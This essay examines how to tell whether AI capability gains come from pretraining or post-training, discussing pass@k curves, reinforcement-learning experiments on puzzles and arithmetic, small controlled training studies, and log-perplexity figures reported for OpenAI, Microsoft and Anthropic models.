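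In an average pass@k curve, losses on some problems can therefore cancel out gains on others. To find out whether post-training added an ability, evaluators should look for individual tasks that the post-trained model solves and the base model doesn't, as well as checking whether the curves cross.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is one of the main counterexamples to the view that such training only makes existing abilities reliable. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and reported that it gained abilities on tasks where the starting model did poorly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the clearest gains were on puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters.

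ProRL was one of the two small models for which Yang confirmed a crossing. On the competition problems, it led its starting model by 11.4 points with one attempt and trailed by 2.1 points with 128. This shows that long training doesn't extend a model's reach on everything, but the claim about puzzles could still hold, because a model can gain reach on one kind of task and lose it on another. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the full effect of post-training from that of pretraining.

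Sun and colleagues provide a stronger example. It uses Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming syntax for the game and wrote new puzzles, so that models couldn't have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 0% on these at pass@128. If that means it failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was below about 0.023%, with 95% confidence.

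Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here, because GRPO learns nothing from a puzzle when every attempt at it fails. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in stages:

1. They gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, and the model still wrote fully correct programs in less than 1% of attempts.
2. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

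Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps involved about 346,000 attempts. Even if the first stage had raised the success rate to only 1 in 10,000, the second would have produced about 35 correct programs to learn from. Reinforcement learning can therefore find and amplify successes so rare that 128 attempts would probably miss them.

Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The experiment shows that further post-training can add a lot to such a model, but it doesn't measure how much post-training as a whole added to the base model. Alibaba's post-training may have removed some rare solutions, as reinforcement learning did in Yue and colleagues' tests. The base model probably wouldn't have done much better on such an unfamiliar syntax, but an evaluator would have to sample it to check.

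The training recipe also mattered. In another experiment, the model practised on basic puzzles and then on a second kind before it reached the target family. It learned to solve the target puzzles when the second kind involved matching patterns but not when it involved numbers, although the two kinds were about equally difficult. On a harder family of puzzles, even partial credit produced no complete solutions. Two other studies found that extra guidance can help where ordinary reinforcement learning stalls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a small model for getting closer to a target text let it learn things that a reward for exact matches didn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a teacher's help on a few problems at the edge of a model's ability improved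 pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did, though some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

### Tasks with many steps

Base models may be less likely to catch up on tasks that take many steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on four such tasks, including writing code with feedback and querying databases. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of samples per task (k) increased.

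This advantage shrank when the models had few turns, and on some tasks the base model did better. When Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situation in the coding task, the trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, this rose to 67.3%. Training seems to have mainly improved the models' ability to recover from errors and keep going.

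Repeated sampling can miss abilities on long tasks. Suppose a task requires 50 consecutive correct steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is only 0.2%. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed in 7.7% of single attempts. The task would go from apparently impossible to sometimes possible, although the base model could already do each step fairly well. This is a serious concern for games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

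### Lucky guesses

Repeated sampling also gives a model many chances to guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The invented operation ∘ has seven possible answers, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 92% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

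*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, a measure that counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts are correct. With τ set to 20%, a few correct answers in 1,000 attempts wouldn't count, whether they were lucky guesses or genuine solutions. This makes the measure better for testing reliability than for finding rare abilities. For a suite of unfamiliar tasks, it would be better to require answers that are hard to guess, such as a working program or a complete series of moves.

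### Choosing the settings in advance

The conclusion can depend on k. Post-training would appear to have added the ability to solve about six of the 29 school mathematics problems at k = 8, but none at k = 64. Evaluators should therefore choose k before they see any results. Otherwise, they could stop sampling early to show that post-training had created an ability, or continue until the base model succeeded to show that it hadn't.

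Evaluators should also use separate attempts to select tasks and to test models on them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems into groups by the base model's success rate. One group contains problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for a success to show up in 256 attempts (about 0.2% to 10%). The researchers assigned problems to groups using one set of attempts and compared the models using another. Without this separation, some problems would look impossible for the base model only because it had been unlucky. The same thing happens when an evaluator keeps only the tasks that an old model failed.

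Sampling settings also affect which solutions the model can find. Yue's team and Yang both used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. They also set top-p to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. If a solution depends on choosing a token with a 1% probability when another token has 99%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the 1% to about 0.05%. Top-p then removes the token entirely, so the model would never find that solution, however many attempts it made.

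Yue and colleagues' base model became less coherent at temperatures above 1.0, so raising the temperature doesn't always help. They also tested whether their trained models fell behind only because their answers were less varied. When they raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, it did slightly better but still fell behind the base model at large k. An evaluator could try several temperatures on a separate set of tasks and use the best one for each model.

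### When a rare success counts as an ability

Even with perfect measurements, people could disagree about whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has the ability. The answer depends partly on whether anyone can recognise the success. Someone writing a software exploit can run each version to see if it works, and 3,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But someone asking for medical advice can't test each answer this way, so one correct answer among 999 wrong ones is useless to them.

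Li and Liu define accessible support relative to a compute budget, a sampling method and a way of judging the results. They distinguish behaviours that a model produces routinely, rare ones that appear with more attempts, and those that require a series of unlikely steps, careful planning or tools.

By this definition, the staged training on Manufactoria created an ability relative to a budget of 128 attempts, though it might count as elicitation relative to a budget of a million. Li and Liu don't give a single measure of accessible support, so evaluators must choose the budget. For a safety test, a reasonable choice is the number of attempts a capable attacker could make. Evaluators can then report the result without claiming that the ability was absent at every budget.

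### Testing the component skills

When a base model never solves a task, Qu proposes testing its component skills separately from complete solutions to see how close it is. Someone other than the model under test first breaks a correct solution into steps. The base model then tries each step alone, with clear instructions and the correct intermediate result. Its component-skill score is its success rate on the weakest step. The evaluator can also supply the first few steps of a solution and see whether the model can finish it.

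Qu tried the first part of this with two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order to 40718 gives 07184 and then 37184. Qu fine-tuned three small models differently, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on problems that required two to four operations. The table gives pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

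| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 300 combined examples | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
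| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Whether a model ever produced a complete solution before reinforcement learning was a good predictor of whether it would improve. All nine models that had produced one improved, and of the nine that had not, eight stayed at zero. The exception was the Gemma model that had learned both operations separately. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so there were some successes to reinforce even though the model had failed every test problem.

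Component skills were a poorer predictor. All three models that had learned both operations separately could do each almost perfectly, but two never learned to combine the operations. Three other models improved although they almost always failed the second operation when tested on it alone. They had apparently learned to use it only within longer solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring component skills improves on predictions from sampling complete solutions. The results may differ for larger models and natural tasks, but the evaluator would then also have to decide what the component skills are, and most real problems can be broken down in several ways.

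## Training small models to vary one stage at a time

Qu started from models that Alibaba and Google had already trained, so nobody outside those companies knows what was in the pretraining data. Researchers who train their own models from scratch know every document in the training data, so they can write test tasks that are certain to be new to the model. They can also change one stage of training and repeat the others exactly.

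The drawback is cost. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 4.2, estimates that pretraining one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. Most experiments of this kind therefore use much smaller models, and many use artificial tasks.

### Problems with a known number of steps

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. To make each problem, a program drew a graph in which each quantity depended on earlier ones, then turned it into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo. The number of operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step matched the graph, so a lucky guess at the final answer didn't count.

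Pretraining included only problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the base model could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning several times from this base model, using about 200,000 problems each time and varying only the difficulty between runs.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt but never raised pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. On longer problems, the gains depended on how hard the practice problems were. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, which no stage of training had included. The largest improvement was 42%. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations gave the model too few successes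 to learn from, and practice within the pretraining range soon stopped helping.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the two accounts of reinforcement learning. In their view, Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities because they tested mathematics and programming that pretraining had covered well, while Sun and colleagues saw them on invented puzzles that pretraining hadn't covered. The explanation is plausible, but pass@128 stayed flat on short problems partly because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are more informative, although the base model might also solve some of them if given more than 128 attempts.

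### How much pretraining has to cover

A second experiment changed the pretraining data instead and kept the reinforcement learning the same. Pretraining used zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and a varying share of school problems with only 2 operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations.

When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to teach the longer ones. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems requiring 20 operations, and pass@128 improved by up to 60%. Pretraining had to include the school setting, but only in its simplest form.

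The 1% threshold doesn't hold in general. In another run, school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining but included long ones, and reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then improved performance on school problems too. Every model also saw 10 billion tokens, so the results don't show whether a model needs 1% of the data or about 100 million tokens. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, like Microsoft AI's, 1% would be 300 billion tokens, while 100 million tokens would be about 0.0003%.

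In a third experiment, the most relevant to attribution, the researchers varied the share of pretraining problems with 8 to 10 operations, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Models that saw more of the 8-to-10-operation problems in pretraining scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning added the most at an intermediate share. When these problems made up 20% of pretraining, it added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It added less when pretraining included hardly any of them, because the model had too little relevant skill to build on, and also when the share was large, because the model already scored well without it. An evaluator could therefore find the same post-training very effective on one base model and nearly useless on another.

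Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, derive a similar result for a simplified transformer that estimates the weights of a linear equation from examples. In their model, fine-tuning changes the solution only in directions that its examples cover and leaves the rest of what the model learned in pretraining unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore works best on a small set of examples that are hard for the base model. Reinforcement learning needs many examples that aren't too hard. However, the analysis treats reinforcement learning as regression on final answers and leaves out repeated attempts, so it can't describe how a model finds and amplifies a rare success.

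### Mid-training or more reinforcement learning

To compare mid-training with reinforcement learning fairly, Zhang, Neubig and Yue needed a common unit of compute. Next-token training takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token. Their reinforcement learning takes about 10, of which 2 generate the token, 2 compare it with a reference model and 6 update the weights. Each practice problem involved six attempts, and the researchers counted 2,048 tokens for each, so one problem cost as much as

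10/6 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480

tokens of mid-training. They then divided fixed budgets between the two stages in different proportions. Both stages mainly used problems with 11 to 14 operations, but mid-training showed the model worked solutions while reinforcement learning rewarded its own.

Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% was best on the hardest problems, those with 15 to 20. A combination of the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these problems. But with budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems.

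A developer can use the same problems in mid-training or post-training, so the stage credited with the resulting gain may depend on little more than the developer's schedule. *Front-Loading Reasoning* tested one version of this choice by moving reasoning data into pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles that varies only when a model trains on a set of 796,175 worked examples. The examples are either used in a separate mid-training stage or mixed into pretraining or reinforcement learning.

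### Larger models and longer pretraining

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary web text instead of generated problems. The researchers trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, using pretraining, mid-training on mathematics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

They completed the full training schedule for each model instead of taking checkpoints from one long run. Developers usually make each training step smaller towards the end of a run, which improves the model. A checkpoint from the middle of a run lacks this improvement, so it may look worse than a model whose training was meant to end there. An evaluator who asks a developer for intermediate checkpoints should expect the same problem.

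The table shows single-attempt accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. All five models had the same mid-training on 50 billion tokens, the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% |
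| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% |

Quadrupling the model's size slightly lowered its score with 80 billion tokens of pretraining but raised it by about 10 points with 160 billion. The smaller model trained on 320 billion tokens did better than the larger one trained on 80 billion, although both used the same pretraining compute. The effect of scale therefore depends on how a developer divides compute between parameters and text. The sudden improvement at 160 billion tokens is surprising, and the evidence for it comes from only two 4-billion-parameter models.

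Reinforcement learning added between 4 and 6 points in every row, so these results show little of the strong dependence on pretraining that Zhang, Neubig and Yue found. This may be because the shared mid-training gave all five models the same preparation in mathematics. When Qi and colleagues varied the mid-training instead, the benefit of reinforcement learning tended to grow as they added mathematical text. Without any mid-training, reinforcement learning could leave the model worse than fine-tuning alone, both on majority votes and on pass@16.

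Chess provides a more detailed measurement of this dependence. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on possible continuations, and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

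R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the pretraining loss (the error in predicting moves in games held out of training), C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in C. It depends on the model's size N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T. Longer pretraining therefore raised the models' scores at a given amount of reinforcement learning and also increased the improvement from further reinforcement learning. The second effect is an interaction, the part of a gain that requires both longer pretraining and more reinforcement learning.

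The fit covers puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the strongest models already scored near the maximum and had less room to improve, so the interaction again depends partly on where scores fall on the scale. Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model.

Since a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could also see how reinforcement learning changed the probability of each. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. This helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved for the larger models. Moving an unlikely correct move into the top three doesn't prove that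 training created a new ability, because a move with a 4% probability would almost certainly appear at least once in 128 attempts.

### Skills missing after pretraining

In *Physics of Language Models*, part 2.2, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could add a skill that pretraining had left out. They pretrained models on generated school mathematics problems with error-free solutions. After a very small adjustment, the models could detect wrong steps in their own work with over 99% accuracy, so pretraining had already taught them most of what they needed to detect errors.

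The ability to correct mistakes was much harder to add. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on solutions that contained errors followed by corrections, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Accuracy barely improved across a wide range of settings. Models pretrained on such solutions did better than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. Fine-tuning all the weights also worked when there was enough data, but the researchers say that this resembles continued pretraining. The result shows a limit of light fine-tuning, but more extensive post-training might still teach the skill, and the comparison didn't include reinforcement learning.

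Allen-Zhu uses this result to argue that developers should put reasoning examples into pretraining early. The argument also draws on 64 new models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. One test gives the birth years of three people, pairs each of them with a new person of the same age, and asks when one of the new people was born. Nearly all the models scored within 5 percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

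These were all base models, and they weren't taught the skill after pretraining. They also had to give the year immediately, so they couldn't first write down whose birth year they needed. Post-training that teaches models to write out their reasoning might overcome this weakness. The 64 models therefore show that pretraining on a trillion tokens can fail to teach a very simple skill, but not that a short later stage would fail too. The evidence for that comes from earlier experiments like those of Ye and colleagues, and applies mainly to light fine-tuning.

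### Better data, better recipes and more compute

Even if a developer shows that a gain came from pretraining, scale may not be the cause. An experiment from September 2026 tested how much pretraining could improve with a fixed amount of compute. The researchers chose one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the training algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

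They trained models on combinations of these and compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Text-prediction error wouldn't have been a fair measure, since the models were trained on different texts. At 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. In a four-model grid, both improvements would be counted as effects of pretraining, although neither used more compute.

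Measured in compute, the joint improvement was 1.57 times per year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the two separate figures would give about 44 times, so the gains overlap substantially. In benchmark points, however, the effects looked nearly independent. Adding one number for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. The researchers trained each model only once, so the other 12% includes random variation as well as any interaction between recipe and data.

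The balance between data and recipes may be quite different for frontier models. The researchers point out that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text and may gain more from filtering than large ones do. Many recipe improvements are also meant to keep very large training runs stable, so they help little in small ones. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these tests, which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English.

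A developer could isolate the effect of scale by training a model with the new recipe and data but only the old model's compute. Its difference from the new base model would come from extra compute, and its difference from the old one would come from better data and recipes. A full-size run just for this comparison would be expensive, but developers such as Microsoft AI already train series of smaller models to test new recipes. These smaller models could provide an estimate if the new recipe's advantage doesn't change much with size.

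### From small models to frontier models

Pretraining compute, which is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, varies enormously among these studies.

| Study | Largest model | Approximate pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | 100 million parameters | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Shen and colleagues (chess) | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Qi and colleagues | 4 billion | 8 × 10²¹ |
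| Allen-Zhu | 8 billion | 5 × 10²² |

The most tightly controlled experiment, by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, is also the smallest. Microsoft AI pretrained a far larger model on 3,000 times as many tokens.

Small experiments can miss real effects. Allen-Zhu tested an addition to the Transformer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, its benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens and better data, the addition improved the average benchmark score in all eight matched comparisons. Experiments on artificial tasks with models of under 100 million parameters had predicted this benefit. That is a good reason to take such tasks seriously for comparing model designs, but weaker support for using them to predict the effects of reinforcement learning, which the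 eight comparisons didn't include.

The reinforcement learning in the word-problem study was also narrow. Training on 200,000 problems used about 40% as much compute as pretraining, by the researchers' own conversion, but all the problems were of one kind, with exact answers. Frontier developers train on programming, science and long tasks with tools. A model that practises so many things might combine skills in ways that a model trained only on arithmetic word problems can't. It's also much harder to tell whether a task lies outside a frontier model's pretraining data than to count operations in a generated problem.

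For these reasons, evaluators shouldn't apply the 1% threshold or the best split between mid-training and reinforcement learning to a frontier model. The finding that the effect of post-training depends on earlier training has better support, because it appeared in word problems, in chess and in models trained on web text. If a developer reports that reinforcement learning added 20 points, the figure applies to that base model and those tasks. The same training might add much less to the next base model if its pretraining already covers more of what the tasks require.

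An average over many tasks can hide this dependence. Zhang, Neubig and Yue advise developers to choose practice problems that a model usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves in many. Evaluators could similarly group unfamiliar tasks by how often the old base model solves them, using separate attempts from those that measure the gain, and then divide each group's gain between pretraining and post-training. Post-training might account for most of the gain on tasks the old base model sometimes solved, and better pretraining for most of the gain on tasks it never solved.

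## Measuring pretraining by its loss on held-out text

Few developers will train extra frontier models just to find out where a gain came from, but testing the base models they already have takes very little compute. The developer measures how well each model predicts a text that was not in any of their training data, which can show whether pretraining improved between two releases.

### Log-perplexity

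The standard measure is log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token tᵢ after reading the ones before it. In Raschka's example, the evaluator shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gives to "chocolate". Lower losses are better.

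Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to the correct token at three successive points. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, the typical probability is 36%. This is the geometric mean, and it is lower than the ordinary average of 50% because the measure heavily penalises low probabilities for the correct token.

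A log-perplexity of 0.91 therefore means a typical probability of about 40% on the correct token, and 0.76 means about 47%. This difference compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the exact text a probability e¹⁵ (about three million) times higher than the model at 0.91 does.

The average loss doesn't show which tokens a model got better at predicting. In a computer program, many tokens, such as closing brackets, are nearly certain. If 80% of the tokens have a loss of 0.05 each, an overall average of 0.91 means that the other 20% average 4.35, a typical probability of 1.3%. If all the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 came from those difficult tokens, their typical probability would roughly double, to 2.7%.

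Log-perplexity isolates the base model because the developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses this independence from reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The model also doesn't have to answer a question, so it can't fail by using the wrong format, and the harness and thinking time don't matter. If the developer measures the loss after mid-training, though, the result covers both pretraining and mid-training, so an evaluator should ask which checkpoint the developer used.

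### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase and was not in the training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on this measure. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. He reports major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76. He expects further abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

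A smooth fall in loss could plausibly produce sudden successes on long proofs, because small improvements at each step add up. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, and he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, accepts the account of the mathematics results but doubts it shows that the lower loss caused them, since everything about the models was improving over time. OpenAI could test this by applying its earlier post-training to the newer base model and giving it the same problems.

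Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, soon reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He described this as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given Microsoft access to the text, and both companies' models use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Other developers' figures wouldn't be directly comparable unless they used the same text and tokenizer.

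### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's series of 13 models for METR. They plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

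The exact ratio is uncertain, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10 times, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR also found no equal acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. This makes it risky to predict a gain in ability from a fall in loss.

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

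Release decisions may also explain part of it. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, had a loss of 0.876. Later releases up to GPT-5.2 had higher losses, close to GPT-4's, so OpenAI could have offered a better base model than the ones it released. As Epoch AI argued about GPT-5, the company was concentrating on post-training smaller models. If it then returned to larger base models in 2026, the loss of its releases would have fallen quickly even if its pretraining methods had been improving steadily.

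Outsiders would need the date and compute of each training run, and each model's loss on other kinds of text, to separate these explanations.

### Plotting scores against loss

An evaluator can plot each version's score on a suite of unfamiliar tasks against its base model's loss (log-perplexity) on held-out text. Every version should have the same harness and tools. If the score rises while the loss stays the same, the gain probably came from post-training or thinking time. If the score rises as the loss falls, better pretraining may be responsible, but the developer has usually changed the post-training too.

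The loss can also fall without much change in the score. The tasks may be too hard for both versions, or the developer may not yet have given the new base model enough post-training for its improvement to raise the score.

Kaplan made a comparison of this kind using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 reports these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | AECI score |
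|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved, so it is hard to attribute much of the gain to better text prediction. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

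The difference between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret. The score rose by 27 points and the loss fell by 0.141, but OpenAI also had more than a year to improve its post-training. We can't tell from these two models alone how much of the gain came from the lower loss and how much from better post-training.

Anthropic's models also scored differently at the same or nearly the same loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. More recently, an unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. The August model may have had less post-training than Fable 5.2.

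AECI is a poor substitute for a suite of unfamiliar tasks, because developers may have trained their models on the kinds of problems in its benchmarks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores described at the start are more relevant, and they can be placed roughly on the same plot. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and Mowshowitz estimates from OpenAI's chart that its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, with a loss somewhere near Microsoft's 0.819. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761.

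Scores on these unfamiliar games therefore rose as the loss fell, which is what we'd expect if better pretraining had helped. But to isolate the effect of pretraining, we'd need to compare models with the same loss and different post-training, and these aren't easy to find. The earlier models also scored too close to zero for us to see what post-training could do on this test.

### An estimate from open models

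A larger set of models makes it possible to fit an equation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The equation was

S = a + bL + ct,

where S is the ECI score of the post-trained model, L is the log-perplexity of its base model (corrected for differences between tokenizers) and t is the release date. It fitted the scores well (R² = 0.90). The coefficient c shows how much scores rose each year among models with the same loss, and its estimated value was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

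Over the same period, the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Excluding some models or changing the method moved the estimate, sometimes considerably, but the original estimate stayed within the error bars of every variation.

Some of the 52% may not come from post-training, because the date in the equation stands for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, including longer thinking. The other 48% isn't necessarily due to pretraining either, because developers with better base models may also have had better post-training. The two rates also describe different groups, since the 6.9 points come from all 19 models and the 13.3 points follow only the best ones.

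Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. But the method suits developers well, because they know the losses of many of their own models and can replace the release date with the actual amount of reinforcement learning.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's chart that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as an exception because it was larger. The scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support much of this, as does the timing of the wider acceleration in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places that acceleration in the same few months as heavier reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

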